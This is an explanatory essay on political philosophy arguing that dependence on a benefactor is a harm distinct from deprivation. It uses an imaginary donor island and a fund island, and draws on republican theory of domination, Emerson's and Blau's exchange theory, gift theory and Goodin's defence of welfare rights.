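# Dependence on a benefactor as a harm distinct from deprivation

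## How dependence differs from deprivation

Dependence means needing something that another party controls, while deprivation means lacking what one needs, whoever controls it. The two often occur together, because people who cannot support themselves usually live on what others give them, and discussions of poverty tend to treat them as one. An old line of argument distinguishes them. It draws on Roman law, republican and feminist writers of the eighteenth century gave it much of its shape, and a number of political philosophers have revived it since the 1990s. They hold that a person with enough food, housing and money still has grounds for complaint if somebody else decides whether they keep them.

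In its strongest form, the claim is that two people can live on the same goods, services or money, and lack nothing, yet one may be worse placed because of who controls the supply. Wives without property, workers in company housing and governments that live on foreign aid have all depended on others in roughly this way. A population living wholly on the output of AI systems it did not control would also be dependent in this way, though none exists today.

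### Two islands

On two imaginary islands, every resident receives 20,000 dollars a year and has no other income. Residents of the fund island jointly own an investment fund, elect its trustees and draw its returns under a published rule. Residents of the donor island get the same sum every January from a rich man overseas, who has never missed a payment but has never promised to make the next one. Diets, houses and schools are the same on both islands, so an inspector who measured only what people had would find no difference and no deprivation. No real pair of places is this well matched, and people who live on gifts are usually poor as well, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble comes from dependence and how much from deprivation.

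A benefactor is whoever supplies provision and can decide whether it continues. Here it is the donor, but a firm, a party or a state can fill the same role. Dependence means needing provision that another controls and that is hard to get elsewhere. Someone with a good exit option, meaning another way to meet the same need without too much hardship, is barely dependent. The political theorist Frank Lovett applied this test to jobs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018): an employee who can easily find an equally good post has low exit costs and so depends little on the present employer. If a ferry ran from the donor island to a mainland with plenty of work at similar pay, a decision by the donor to stop giving would be only an inconvenience.

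Discretion is the benefactor's freedom to give, refuse or change provision without having to follow a rule or answer to the recipient. It comes in degrees. If the donor signed a thirty-year contract that a court would enforce, the islanders would need his money as much as before, but he would lose most of his discretion over it. Discretion differs from conditionality, which means making provision depend on the recipient's conduct, and either can exist without the other. The donor has complete discretion and sets no conditions, while a welfare office may apply strict conditions but have no discretion because a statute fixes every detail.

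A donor's condition puts more pressure on a recipient who has fewer alternatives to the gift. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit observes that a reward one can refuse adds an option, whereas an offer one cannot refuse reduces freedom as a penalty would. An islander with a salary could ignore a bonus for attending the donor's church. But if an islander were living on the donor's 20,000 dollars and the donor made all of it depend on attendance, the option of staying home on Sunday would be replaced by staying home and going hungry.

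The fund islanders are not self-sufficient either. They live on a fund that trustees manage and a majority can redirect, and a resident in a permanent minority might find her neighbours no easier to deal with than a donor. But unlike an islander who depends on a donor, she has a vote over the fund and a rule she can hold the trustees to.

### Four complaints

The most obvious complaint on the donor island is insecurity, since the payments may end. If the chance of that is 3 per cent in any year, the chance of twenty unbroken years is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 per cent, and a resident deciding whether to build a house or have a third child has to take this into account. But if a market crash has the same 3 per cent chance of wiping out the fund on the other island, expected income is equal on both, and the risks differ only in their source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy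 distinguishes misfortunes to which everyone is vulnerable, such as bad weather and disease, from complaints against other people. A crash is close to bad weather, whereas a donor who stops paying has made a decision. Taken alone, insecurity gives weak support to the idea that dependence is a separate harm, because it is largely the fear of future deprivation, and a sufficiently reliable donor or a good insurance policy would address it.

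Because the risk depends on the donor's will, islanders who rely on him can lower it by pleasing him, whereas nobody can lower the risk of a crash that way. An editor might drop a critical article, the council might name a school after him, and voters might pass over a candidate he is known to dislike, all without his asking. This need to keep the donor content is subjection. It makes a long record of uninterrupted payment hard to interpret, since the residents' own caution may have helped to produce it. Victoria Costa made a parallel point about women who escape men's interference by charm, flattery or keeping out of the way. She argued that a theory that counts only actual or attempted interference must class them as undominated. The encyclopedia entry that cites Costa also cites Marilyn Friedman, who prefers such a theory because almost everybody has the capacity to interfere with somebody,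 so objecting to mere capacity risks objecting to ordinary life.

Debt works differently from both. The islanders have nothing the donor wants and cannot repay him, so the imbalance grows with each January payment. After ten years, each resident has received 200,000 dollars and returned nothing. Reliable payments ease insecurity, but they make this complaint worse. The complaint assumes that the money is a gift. If the donor had made his fortune by emptying the island's fishing grounds, the residents could regard the payments as restitution and owe him nothing.

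The last complaint is about standing. Others see the islanders as recipients, and in time the islanders may see themselves that way. Low standing and subjection can each occur without the other. Andreas Schmidt has argued that two equally matched gunslingers dominate each other, since either could end the other's choices in an instant. Callum Zavos MacRae replied that each depends on the other's arbitrary will without being dominated, because the evil in slavery and tyranny was always unequal status. Whether or not such cases count as domination, two islands that each supplied half of what the other needed would both have to avoid angering the other, though neither would rank lower. Conversely, a pensioner whose payments no official can cut or stop may still hear neighbours call her a scrounger.

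### Three senses of harm

People who disagree about whether the donor islanders are harmed may be using "harm" in different senses. It can mean that a person's prospects, weighted by probability, are worse than they would otherwise be. It can mean a present limit on what a person can do, because an option is closed or has become harder to take. Or it can mean a wrong in the relationship, where the way one party stands towards another gives cause for resentment even if prospects and options are unaffected.

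| Complaint | Must the donor stop? | Sense of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | No, but there must be a real chance that he will | Worse expected future; a present limit where residents put off plans |
| Subjection | No; it is enough that he can | Present limit where residents guard their conduct; a wrong in the relationship even where they do not |
| Debt | No; it grows while he pays | Wrong in the relationship; a present limit if he calls in favours |
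| Standing | No; it needs attitudes or norms that rank recipients lower | Wrong in the relationship; a present limit where others stop listening to recipients |

Insecurity can harm the residents even if the donor never stops paying. They lose no income, but those who put off building houses for fear that he would stop have gone without the houses. A critic could say in hindsight that only the fear hurt them, but the risk of losing the income already made them worse off when they were making their plans. That risk disappears only if the donor cannot stop, or if everyone knows for certain that he will not.

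Debt is the hardest of the four to count as a harm. The donor did nothing wrong by giving, and it seems odd to speak of a wrong when nobody has behaved badly. Perhaps the most one can say is that unreturned giving leaves the recipient permanently indebted to the donor, and that this becomes a clear loss when the donor asks for something.

The main dispute is whether dependence harms someone when it has no visible effect on her life. A donor islander might never think about the donor or adjust her behaviour to please him, and he might in fact never cut her off. Her prospects are then as good as a fund islander's, and she does as she likes. Anyone who thinks harm must make a difference to the life a person actually lives will say she has suffered none. The historian Quentin Skinner takes the opposite view in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), arguing that anyone subject to a master's will, however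 kind the master, acts partly by his permission and so is not free. Intuitions don't clearly favour either side. Lovett's distinction between the structure of a relationship and its outcomes supports Skinner, since an employer can have the power to dismiss staff at will without ever using it, and people commonly object to the power itself. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the case of a Columbus who sailed round the edge of the Americas and never landed. He had the power to destroy, but it would still be strange to call that voyage European domination.

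The claim that dependence is distinct from deprivation therefore does not rest on the carefree islander. Most people in her position do think about the donor, and once they guard their conduct they have already lost something, even if they are well fed and no interruption is expected. The stronger claim, that she too has a complaint, requires the third sense of harm, but readers who reject that sense can still accept much of the argument.

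### Early history

Rachel Hammersley's blog post *Liberty as Independence*, named after Skinner's book, traces the idea to the contrast between free person and slave in the Digest, the sixth-century compilation of Roman law. A slave depended on a master's will, whether or not the master physically constrained him. Roman rulers could treat this dependence separately from ill-treatment. When slaves in Baetica, in what is now southern Spain, fled to the emperor's statue to complain of their owner, Antoninus Pius told the governor to investigate and, if the owner had been too severe, to have them sold so that they could not return to him. He wrote in the same order that relief from cruelty and hunger should not be denied, but that masters' power over slaves should remain unimpaired. The slaves might get a better master, but they would still depend on his will.

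Skinner argues that English-speaking writers widely understood liberty as this kind of independence until the last decades of the eighteenth century, when the view that liberty is simply the absence of restraint replaced it. He attributes the change to conservative alarm at the American and French revolutions, whose supporters had demanded independence for equal citizens. He also concedes that some defenders of the older view called anyone under another's power a slave, which drastically understated the horror of chattel slavery, and that in practice only a small male elite had the independence they praised.

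Robert Sparling (2013), in *Political Corruption and the Concept of Dependence in Republican Thought*, adds that early republicans used "dependence" for both the position of the courtier who must submit or be executed and material subordination that corrupts, as when members of parliament lived on the patronage of the court. A legislator bought in this way may have no complaint of his own, but the people he should have represented are harmed. Sparling also points out that if economic dependence makes people unfit for public office, one may conclude either that property should be spread more evenly or that dependants should be kept out of politics. The seventeenth-century theorist James Harrington used this reasoning to argue for both.

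Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew the egalitarian conclusion in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, and none so poor as to have to sell himself. He wanted each citizen to be independent of all the others but very dependent on the city, because only the strength of the state could secure its members' liberty. This is roughly the fund island, with the same worry about majorities. In a footnote, he praised a small republic enclosed by the Mexican empire, which he called Thiascala (Tlaxcala), for going without salt rather than buying it from the Mexicans or even accepting it as a gift. It is doubtful that the Tlaxcalans had as much choice as he supposed, but in his account they reversed the donor island case by accepting deprivation to avoid dependence.

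Mary Wollstonecraft's example in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) is the closest to the donor island. She described sisters whose parents had left them nothing and who lived on their brothers' bounty. Even when the brothers were decent men, they gave as a favour what their sisters had an equal right to. A docile sister might live in tolerable comfort until her brother married. His wife then saw her as an intruder and a burden, and worked on his affections until the sister was sent away, perhaps with a small stipend. Wollstonecraft said she had seen this happen repeatedly. The sister had low standing even while she was comfortable, and she lost that comfort through a change in her brother's household over which she had no say.

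The ninth chapter of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* extends the argument to wives, who should not have to depend on a husband's bounty for subsistence during his life or for support after his death. Wollstonecraft thought that absolute dependence made women cunning and selfish, but she based this on observation, and it needs better evidence. She also gave a reason that doesn't depend on how wives behave, asking, "How can a being be generous who has nothing of its own?" A wife without property can receive from her husband but cannot give him anything in return, because he already owns whatever she would give.

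## How benefits that cannot be returned become power

In the early 1960s, the sociologists Richard Emerson and Peter Blau described how a position like that of Wollstonecraft's propertyless wife gives the other party power. They were interested less in charity than in theories that would cover playmates, lovers, employers and governments. Both traced power to what one party needs and the other can withhold, so on their account the benefactor's motives matter less than one might expect.

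### Emerson's theory

People often call someone powerful without saying over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, thought this a mistake, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He treated power as a property of a relationship and derived it from dependence. A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B controls, and falls as those goals become available to A elsewhere, allowing for what it would cost A to turn to the alternatives. Each party's power over the other then equals the other's dependence:

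- A's power over B = B's dependence on A
- B's power over A = A's dependence on B

Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. It becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse, so a donor who never asks for anything may have as much power as one who meddles constantly. Power can also extend beyond the matter that gave rise to it. Emerson pointed out that someone who depends on another for love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, a donor who supplies only money could use the resulting power to get recipients' votes or make them attend church.

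The stronger party's power advantage is the difference between the two parties' power over each other. If it is zero, the relationship is balanced, but each party can still have power over the other. Emerson compared Leopold and Loeb, who committed a murder together in 1924, with a pair of casual friends. Both relationships might be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had far more power over each other.

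### A worked example

Emerson specified only the direction in which investment and availability each affect dependence and left the exact function to research, so the formula here is only an illustration. Suppose that dependence equals the value of a benefit multiplied by the share of it that cannot be had elsewhere. If recipients value a benefactor's support at 100 and could get 20 per cent of it from other sources, their dependence is 100 × 0.8, or 80. If the benefactor values their compliance at 30 and could get 90 per cent of it from other people, his dependence is 30 × 0.1, or 3, and his power advantage is 80 − 3, or 77.

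Emerson described four "balancing operations" that would reduce the benefactor's power over the recipients. The recipients can come to want the support less (withdrawal) or find other suppliers. They can give the benefactor status, so that he values the relationship more. They can also form a coalition, so that he can't get from one recipient what another refuses.

| Change | Recipients' dependence | Benefactor's dependence | Power advantage |
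|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 3 | 77 |
| Withdrawal: recipients value support at 50 | 40 | 3 | 37 |
| New suppliers: recipients can get 70% elsewhere | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Status: benefactor values what recipients give him at 90 | 80 | 9 | 71 |
| Coalition: benefactor can get only 10% elsewhere | 80 | 27 | 53 |
| Status and coalition together | 80 | 81 | −1 |

Giving the benefactor status is one of the remedies, although it looks like submission. If the islanders name a school after their donor and he comes to enjoy the honour, he has something to lose. Emerson noted that prestige is easy to give and that many people value it highly. In the table, status achieves little by itself because the benefactor can get honours elsewhere, while a coalition that controlled something he badly wanted could remove his advantage altogether. Leverage means having something to withhold that he needs or something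 to threaten that he fears, and a coalition whose members had nothing he wanted would gain none. This would be a difficulty for a population whose labour nobody needed, though no such population exists today.

A coalition also differs from a group of recipients who only help one another. Emerson imagined a child, A, with two playmates who do not know each other. If the two become friends, each has an alternative to A and needs him less. They form a coalition only when they act together in dealing with A, for instance by refusing to play unless he takes turns. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a demand that they form such a coalition.

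The subtraction in the example assumes that one scale can measure both kinds of dependence, which is open to question. In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), the political scientist David Baldwin imagined that A can get B to play the piano while B can get A to rake the yard. He argued that, without a common unit, there is no general answer to which of them has more power. He was criticizing Blau and other exchange theorists, but his objection applies equally to the figure of 77. It does not affect the claim that recipients become less dependent when a second supplier appears, because that claim compares their position only with their own earlier one. It is also hard to believe that a person who needs food and a benefactor who would merely like applause are equally dependent, whatever the units.

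### Cost reduction

Weaker parties may also make a demand less painful to meet without changing the balance of power, which Emerson called cost reduction. In his example, a young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and a man takes her out occasionally while seeing others. When he makes sexual advances, she might give up on dating and turn to a career, which would reduce his power over her. Or she might revise her moral views so that agreeing is less painful, which would leave her just as exposed to his next demand.

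On the donor island, an editor who drops an article critical of the donor may come to think that criticizing the donor is in bad taste. The donor has as much power as before, but he now meets no resistance when he uses it, and an observer would see no conflict. Emerson connected this process with the submissive and "painless" loss of freedom among members of low castes. So a survey that found recipients content with their benefactor's demands wouldn't show that he had little power over them.

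The idea is easy to abuse, though. Anyone who believes a relationship is oppressive can attribute every sign of contentment to cost reduction, and then no evidence would count against the belief. People change their values for many reasons, some of them good, and Emerson said that cost reduction happens in balanced relationships too. Independent evidence would be needed, such as recipients changing their views after the demand arrived and changing them back once they had another source of income.

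### Blau on having no choice but to comply

Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, thought Emerson's emphasis on balancing drew attention away from how the imbalance arises. He recast the four operations as conditions. People who need a service may offer the supplier something he wants enough to provide the service in return, get it elsewhere, take it by force or learn to do without it. If they cannot or will not do any of these, Blau concluded, they have "no other choice but to comply with his wishes", because he can make continued supply depend on their compliance.

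The qualification "or unwilling" weakens the argument a little, because the condition then covers a well-paid manager who could live on less but would rather not, as well as someone who would starve. A few pages later, Blau conceded that supplying a needed benefit gives a very strong but not completely inescapable claim to power, since people may give up the benefit if the demands become too severe. His four conditions imply that recipients will comply up to some limit, which is higher the more they need the benefit.

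Blau measured dependence by the gap between what a supplier provides and the next best alternative. Suppose a job pays $30,000 and the best alternative pays $26,000. The employer can impose longer hours or unpleasant duties until they cancel out the $4,000 difference, but each burden uses up some of his power by making leaving more attractive. The donor islanders' next best alternative is close to nothing, so their benefactor can ask for much more before any of them would give up his money.

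Only a current supplier has this kind of power. Blau observed that other employers can tempt a worker with a better offer, but only the present one can take away what the worker has become used to. Receiving a benefit also tends to create a need for it, because people come to expect what they once managed without. A household may therefore come to depend on a payment that began as a welcome extra, even though the amount and the benefactor have not changed.

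Benefactors keep their power as long as recipients lack alternatives. Blau listed four conditions for this: the benefactor is indifferent to anything the recipients can offer, has a monopoly on the benefit, cannot be forced to provide it, and is helped by values that keep people wanting it. A benefactor need not plan any of these conditions. The only employer in a remote town has a monopoly because of geography, and a rich donor may be indifferent to what recipients can offer because he already has it.

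An indifferent donor and a generous one can look alike because neither asks for a return, but a recipient can have power over a donor who cares about them. If a parent cannot bear to see a child unhappy, the child controls something the parent values highly, and so in Emerson's terms has power despite being unable to repay anything. Such affection gives recipients leverage, but they have no way to enforce it, as Wollstonecraft shows with a dependent sister who loses her brother's support when he marries.

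### Laboratory tests

Emerson reported support from two of his own experiments. Among other results, people conformed more to a group when they were more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. He published these findings as a short list, and later experiments on exchange networks are more informative. According to a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, in *Social Exchange Networks*, researchers typically assign participants at random to positions in a network. Participants then send one another offers on how to divide a fixed sum. If two of them fail to agree before time runs out, neither earns anything from the exchange.

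Karen Cook and Emerson tested the theory in 1978 with networks in which every participant had the same number of possible partners. In the balanced networks all exchanges were worth the same, while in the unbalanced ones an exchange with the central participant was worth more than an exchange with anyone else. The gap in earnings between the central participant and the others shrank to a very low level in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. Since the number of partners was equal, the advantage must have come from the value of the alternatives.

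In 1984 Cook and Gillmore let the two weaker members of a three-person network combine against the stronger one. They often did, and more readily when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the stronger member then divided the profits almost equally, as Emerson's theory predicts.

These results support the direction of the theory better than its details. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 2008 comparison of ten theories of exchange in which a descendant of Emerson's theory came ninth. Participants also lose only a little money if they fail to agree, so the results don't show how much a benefactor could get from people who would otherwise go hungry. But the experiments do have the common unit that Baldwin found missing elsewhere, because both sides want the same money.

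Most of this research also concerns bargaining, whereas benefactors usually give without negotiating. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares the two in the laboratory. The researchers expected participants with better alternatives to exploit that advantage less when people gave benefits separately, with no binding agreement. The results only partly supported this prediction. Giving without bargaining may reduce the use of power, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

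Mutual dependence seems to have quite different effects. Three experiments in Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* supported the view that people become attached to a relationship when they have a lot of power over each other and that power is roughly equal. They tend to stay when better offers appear, give each other token gifts and contribute to joint ventures. This suggests that the trouble on the donor island comes less from how much the islanders need the donor than from how little he needs them.

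### Gifts and the obligation to return them

Gifts create debts as well as power. The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that seemingly voluntary gifts carry obligations to give, accept and repay. Refusing a gift could amount to a declaration of war. Blau saw that the duties to accept and to repay may conflict. People who cannot repay would do best to decline, but declining is an insult or an admission of poverty, so they accept and fall into debt. A rich giver can exploit this. At the potlatch, a ceremony held by the Kwakiutl and other peoples of the American Northwest, hosts gave away and even destroyed great quantities of valuables to shame rivals who could not match them.

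According to Blau, giving implies a claim to superiority, which the recipient can reject by returning something equivalent or confirm by returning nothing. But the balance of gifts alone does not determine who ranks higher. In the Kula, a ceremonial exchange of shell ornaments among islands of the western Pacific, a chief might owe a commoner a gift and still outrank him. Blau argued that this was because people regarded what they gave a chief as payment for his leadership. The islanders who receive the donor's money could likewise accept it for decades without conceding the donor's superiority, if they regarded it as restitution.

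People also find it hard to tell when they have repaid a favour. A house buyer who borrows from a bank owes a definite sum with interest, and feels no gratitude once the contract covers the bank's costs and risks. Blau pointed out that someone who accepts a favour owes an unspecified return. This lets trust build among equals, because each can show good faith by returning small favours before larger ones are exchanged. A recipient with nothing to offer can never show that the debt is settled, and the benefactor may later propose a form of repayment.

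In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that nearly all societies expect people to help those who have helped them, and not to injure them. He allowed that this norm cannot apply in full to children, the old or people with disabilities, who may be unable to repay. Blau agreed that the norm exists but thought that self-interest comes first. A man who borrows his neighbour's tools and never does him a favour will find it harder to borrow them again, and other neighbours will hear about it, so he has reason to reciprocate even if he feels no guilt. If Blau is right, releasing recipients from any duty of gratitude removes only part of the pressure on them, because they still want the support to continue.

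Philosophers had long advised benefactors on how to avoid humiliating the people they help. In *On Benefits*, written in the first century, Seneca told givers to act promptly and then forget what they had given, though he thought recipients should always remember. He praised the philosopher Arcesilaus, who slipped a purse under the pillow of a poor and sick friend so that the man would seem to find the money rather than receive it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that a favour humbles the recipient by making his welfare depend on the giver's generosity, so the giver should behave as though the help were owed or the recipient were honouring him by accepting it. He thought it better still to give in secret. He also held that no repayment fully discharges a debt of gratitude, because the benefactor acted first and without being obliged to. For Blau, by contrast, an adequate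 return restores equality.

This advice addresses the recipient's pride but does little to limit the benefactor's discretion. A donor who gives a tenant the rent each month as if repaying a debt may spare the tenant some embarrassment, but the tenant still needs next month's rent and the donor can still refuse it.

### Anonymous and impersonal giving

When a gift is anonymous or comes from a large organisation, the recipient may have no individual to feel indebted to, but Blau argued that a debt between classes replaces the debt between persons. He acknowledged that donors to organised charity, unlike the old-fashioned lady who took baskets to the poor and received their thanks, never meet the recipients and give mostly to earn the approval of their own peers. But following the German sociologist Georg Simmel, he held that accepting charity marks a person as a pauper, a member of a class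 that owes "collective deference" to those who support it, and that the middle-class people who distribute the help tend to enforce this deference.

Blau proposed this interpretation but did not test it. It is plausible where caseworkers meet claimants and everyone knows who pays, and how organisers describe the aid to recipients may also matter. It is much less plausible where the money arrives without any sign of who gave it. The friend of Arcesilaus who thought he had found the purse by luck could hardly have felt that he owed deference to philosophers as a class. The objection therefore succeeds against debt in some cases, and it is stronger when the gift is better disguised.

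Anonymity doesn't protect people from a donor's power, or not in the same way. Blau's argument about compliance requires only that people need something, have no alternative, and face someone who can stop supplying it, whether or not they are grateful. Suppose the islanders never learned their donor's name, but his lawyer wrote that payments would continue as long as they kept their harbour closed to a certain shipping company. They might resent him and feel they owed him nothing, but they would probably still close the harbour.

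If the unknown donor never communicated, his power would be harder to use. He could stop paying, but the islanders would not know what might please or offend him, so they could not obey him. They would have the insecurity of dependence but little of the subjection, unless they started guessing at his wishes. Recipients become subject to a benefactor only if they have some idea of what he wants and believe he can find out what they do.

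Whether a benefactor gives something all at once or keeps providing it matters more than whether he is anonymous. Someone who gives a family a house outright may leave them with a lasting sense of debt, but he cannot evict them if they later vote against him. If he instead lets them live there rent-free for as long as he likes, he can evict them, even if he never mentions his generosity and they feel no gratitude.

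## Domination and exploitable dependence

Republican theorists hold, following Roman writers, that being free means having no master. Their standard example is a slave who is unfree even though his master is kind. They would say that a family living rent-free in an owner's house also lacks freedom, even if he never says an unkind word to them.

### The slave of a kind master

The argument has four steps:

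1. A kind master never interferes with what his slave chooses to do.
2. He could interfere whenever he liked, and nothing would stop him.
3. The slave is unfree.
4. So a person can be unfree although nobody interferes with him.

The conclusion requires only that the master does not interfere and that the slave is unfree. Since interference has not made the slave unfree, republicans infer that the master's power to interfere must have done so. That inference is open to doubt, because other features of slavery could also explain the lack of freedom. Slave law typically forbade slaves to leave and required runaways to be returned, and it applied to a kind master's slaves as well. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Because so many things are wrong with slavery, the example cannot show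 by itself which of them takes away the slave's freedom.

The donor island removes most of these complications. Nobody owns the islanders, and no patrol will fetch them back if they sail away. The republican argument is then that an islander is unfree because the donor could end her income next January if he wished, even though he has never interfered with her choices. Many people who are sure that the slave is unfree will be less sure about her, which suggests that their intuition about the slave rested partly on ownership and slave law. The republican can still claim that she shares one of the slave's several grounds for complaint.

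It is also unclear whether a donor who stops giving interferes with anyone. On Pettit's definition, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He imagines an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her talk freely at election time, so that she speaks by the employer's permission. The donor can likewise replace "criticize him and keep the income" with "criticize him and lose it". But the employer would be taking away a job the worker already has, whereas each January payment is a new gift, and declining to give someone a present isn't ordinarily interference. Pettit allows that a free person may have good reason to defer to somebody whose patronage she hopes to win.

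The answer may depend on whether the money is a bonus or what the resident lives on. Pettit is chiefly concerned with basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to get material resources. A resident who loses a bonus keeps all of these, but one who loses 20,000 dollars a year and has nothing else loses most of them in practice. Anyone who thinks people have some claim to the means of exercising basic liberties can treat power over her whole income as a power to interfere. Someone who thinks the donor may do as he likes with his own money will probably accept the argument for slaves but reject it here.

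### How much protection is enough

Pettit thinks the law should protect everyone's basic liberties equally, and well enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This "eyeball test" doesn't require complete safety from other people's power. It tolerates a power to impose trivial penalties, and it allows social norms to provide some of the protection, since a rich man who dreads ostracism may be unable to use his wealth against his neighbours. The donor lives overseas and never meets the islanders, so their disapproval probably wouldn't restrain him much.

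The eyeball test does not require self-sufficiency either. Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because he means independence from another's will, not from every contingency. The fund islanders would be destitute without their fund, but they could still pass the test if no trustee or neighbour had unchecked power over their payments.

A person can be dominated without knowing it. Suppose a woman discovers at fifty that what she thought was an inheritance was really a yearly gift from a neighbour, who could have stopped it at any time. On Pettit's account, she has learned that she was less free than she thought. But the neighbour dominated her only if he knew he could stop the gift, because people cannot exercise a power they don't know they have. If the donor forgot that one of his companies was paying the islanders, he would stop dominating them until he remembered.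 Their income might be less secure in the meantime, since the company could drop the payments by accident, but that risk would be closer to a natural hazard than to domination.

### The dispute over arbitrary power

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett analysed domination into three elements, each of which comes in degrees. One party must depend on the relationship, the other must have more power in it, and that power must be arbitrary. Lovett measures dependence by how much a person would lose by leaving, so in his example an employee who could easily find another job depends little on the current one. His second element is close to Emerson's power advantage. All three elements are present to a high degree for the islanders who depend on the donor, because they have no other source of income, little that he wants and no rule to hold him to.

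Theorists disagree most about what makes power arbitrary. Suppose the donor signs a contract under which any resident who criticizes him in print loses two years' payments. He must apply the rule to everyone equally and may not stop payments for any other reason. Lovett calls power arbitrary to the extent that no effective, commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside. The contract therefore makes the donor's power much less arbitrary, and residents at least know the penalty for criticizing him. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forced the person interfering to track the interests and ideas of those affected. By that standard, the contract does little for a resident who wants to criticize the donor. In later work, Pettit put more weight on whether people control the power over them, and the residents had no part in writing this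 rule.

Both approaches have problems. A law that bars a racial minority from public office may be precise, well known and evenly enforced, so Lovett has to condemn it as unjust on grounds other than domination. Pettit's earlier definition counts such a law as domination, but it seems to require a view of people's real interests before anyone can say who is free. Pettit denies that the republican idea of freedom is value-laden. He says critics wrongly read "arbitrary" as a judgement on how somebody uses power, when it means something like "unchecked", which is a factual description of the power itself. In this sense, a donor's unchecked power is arbitrary even if the donor uses it wisely every year.

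Recipients have reason to care about both how firm a rule is and who made it. The islanders could plan around the donor's contract, which is better than guessing at his moods, but they would still have to stay silent to receive their income.

### Goodin's four conditions

The political theorist Robert Goodin, who defended the welfare state in the 1980s, was less concerned with power as such than with what a benefactor could extract by using it. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, quotes his view that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation". Goodin held that dependence is exploitable when four conditions hold together:

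- The two parties have unequal power.
- The weaker party needs the resource to protect a vital interest.
- She relies on one particular supplier for it.
- The supplier has discretion over it.

If all four conditions are necessary, a reformer who cannot change three of them need only remove the fourth. This would be useful to a government that could not make poor people powerful or self-sufficient but could rewrite its benefit rules. Whether removing one condition is enough depends on which one it is.

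Equal power does seem to be enough to prevent either side from imposing one-sided terms, though this is nearly true by definition. The donor and the islanders would have equal power if he came to need the island's harbour as badly as they needed his money. But, as Baldwin complained, the two needs have no common unit, so it would be hard to tell when power had become equal.

Removing the vital need achieves less. If every household had a farm that fed it, the donor could no longer threaten anyone with hunger, but he could still exploit people who badly wanted what he offered. Some film producers, for example, have exploited young actors who did not need the parts to survive. A recipient who can manage without the benefit will refuse the worst demands but may still accept quite bad ones.

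A second supplier helps only if he offers better terms. If ten donors all required church attendance, a resident could switch donors but would still have to attend church to get help. Nineteenth-century American labour reformers made a similar complaint about wage work. The *Journal of United Labor*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that a worker without land or tools could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. A worker looking for a job may not yet be in any particular employer's power, but he cannot refuse them all.

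A donor could not threaten to stop payments that a court would enforce. But a rule itself can be exploitative. A statute might grant every resident an income on condition that they work ten hours a week unpaid on the governor's estate, and give the clerk who pays it no discretion. Whoever controlled the statute could still exploit residents, even though the clerk could not. Taking discretion away from the person who hands out the money protects recipients only from that person, and would end exploitation only if nobody higher up could set exploitative terms.

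So Goodin's claim holds when power is equal or when no one at any level has discretion, and neither situation is common. It seems better to treat his conditions as matters of degree, as Lovett treats his own three. A reform that weakens one of Goodin's conditions makes exploitation harder but not impossible.

### Families, charities and welfare rights

In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin (1985) used the point about discretion against politicians who wanted people to rely on themselves instead of the state. He argued that what they called self-reliance meant, in practice, reliance on families. Families necessarily have discretion over the resources their members need, whereas officials who administer welfare rights need not have any. A father deciding whether to take in his unemployed son, for example, does not have to follow a published rule, and the son cannot appeal the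 decision. Goodin concluded that relying on relatives was morally more objectionable than relying just as heavily on the state.

In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin (1985) extends the contrast to individualized help in general, which would include charity. He argues that the welfare state, unlike such help, can meet the criteria for morally acceptable dependence. A charity usually chooses its own cases, and applicants it turns down can rarely sue. It has this discretion even when it is far kinder than a benefits office.

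Goodin's argument depends heavily on the words "need not" and "can", because he compares families as they must be with welfare offices as they could be. Real offices differ widely in how far the law limits their discretion. Families are also less free to withhold help than he suggests. The law commonly obliges parents to maintain young children, and many parents would sell their house before letting a child go hungry.

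State benefits may also depend on a family relationship. Cockburn reports Carole Pateman's observation that many women had to choose between depending on a patriarchal family and depending on a paternalistic welfare state, which had often included them only as wives and dependants. If a woman is entitled to a pension through her marriage, a clerk may be unable to refuse it, but her husband may be able to end her entitlement by divorcing her, so the discretion that Goodin wanted to remove would remain in the household.

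### Whether the harm is only a risk

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that any of this requires a special idea of freedom. On their "pure negative" view, a person is unfree only to the extent that other people physically prevent her from doing something. They accept that slaves, and wives whom the law does not protect, have lost freedom. But they think their own view already accounts for the loss, as Moen (2020) explains in *The Republican Dilemma*.

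They do this by counting combinations of actions. An islander can publish an article attacking the donor, and she can live in her house all year. But she cannot do both if he would respond to the article by stopping her income and bailiffs would then remove her from the house. This is true even if she never writes the article and he never stops a payment. How much freedom she loses depends on how likely he is to respond in this way.

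One republican objection, much like Costa's, is that if only interference reduced freedom, a slave could free himself by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer can reply that flattery may prevent a beating, but it does not let him stop flattering and still escape one.

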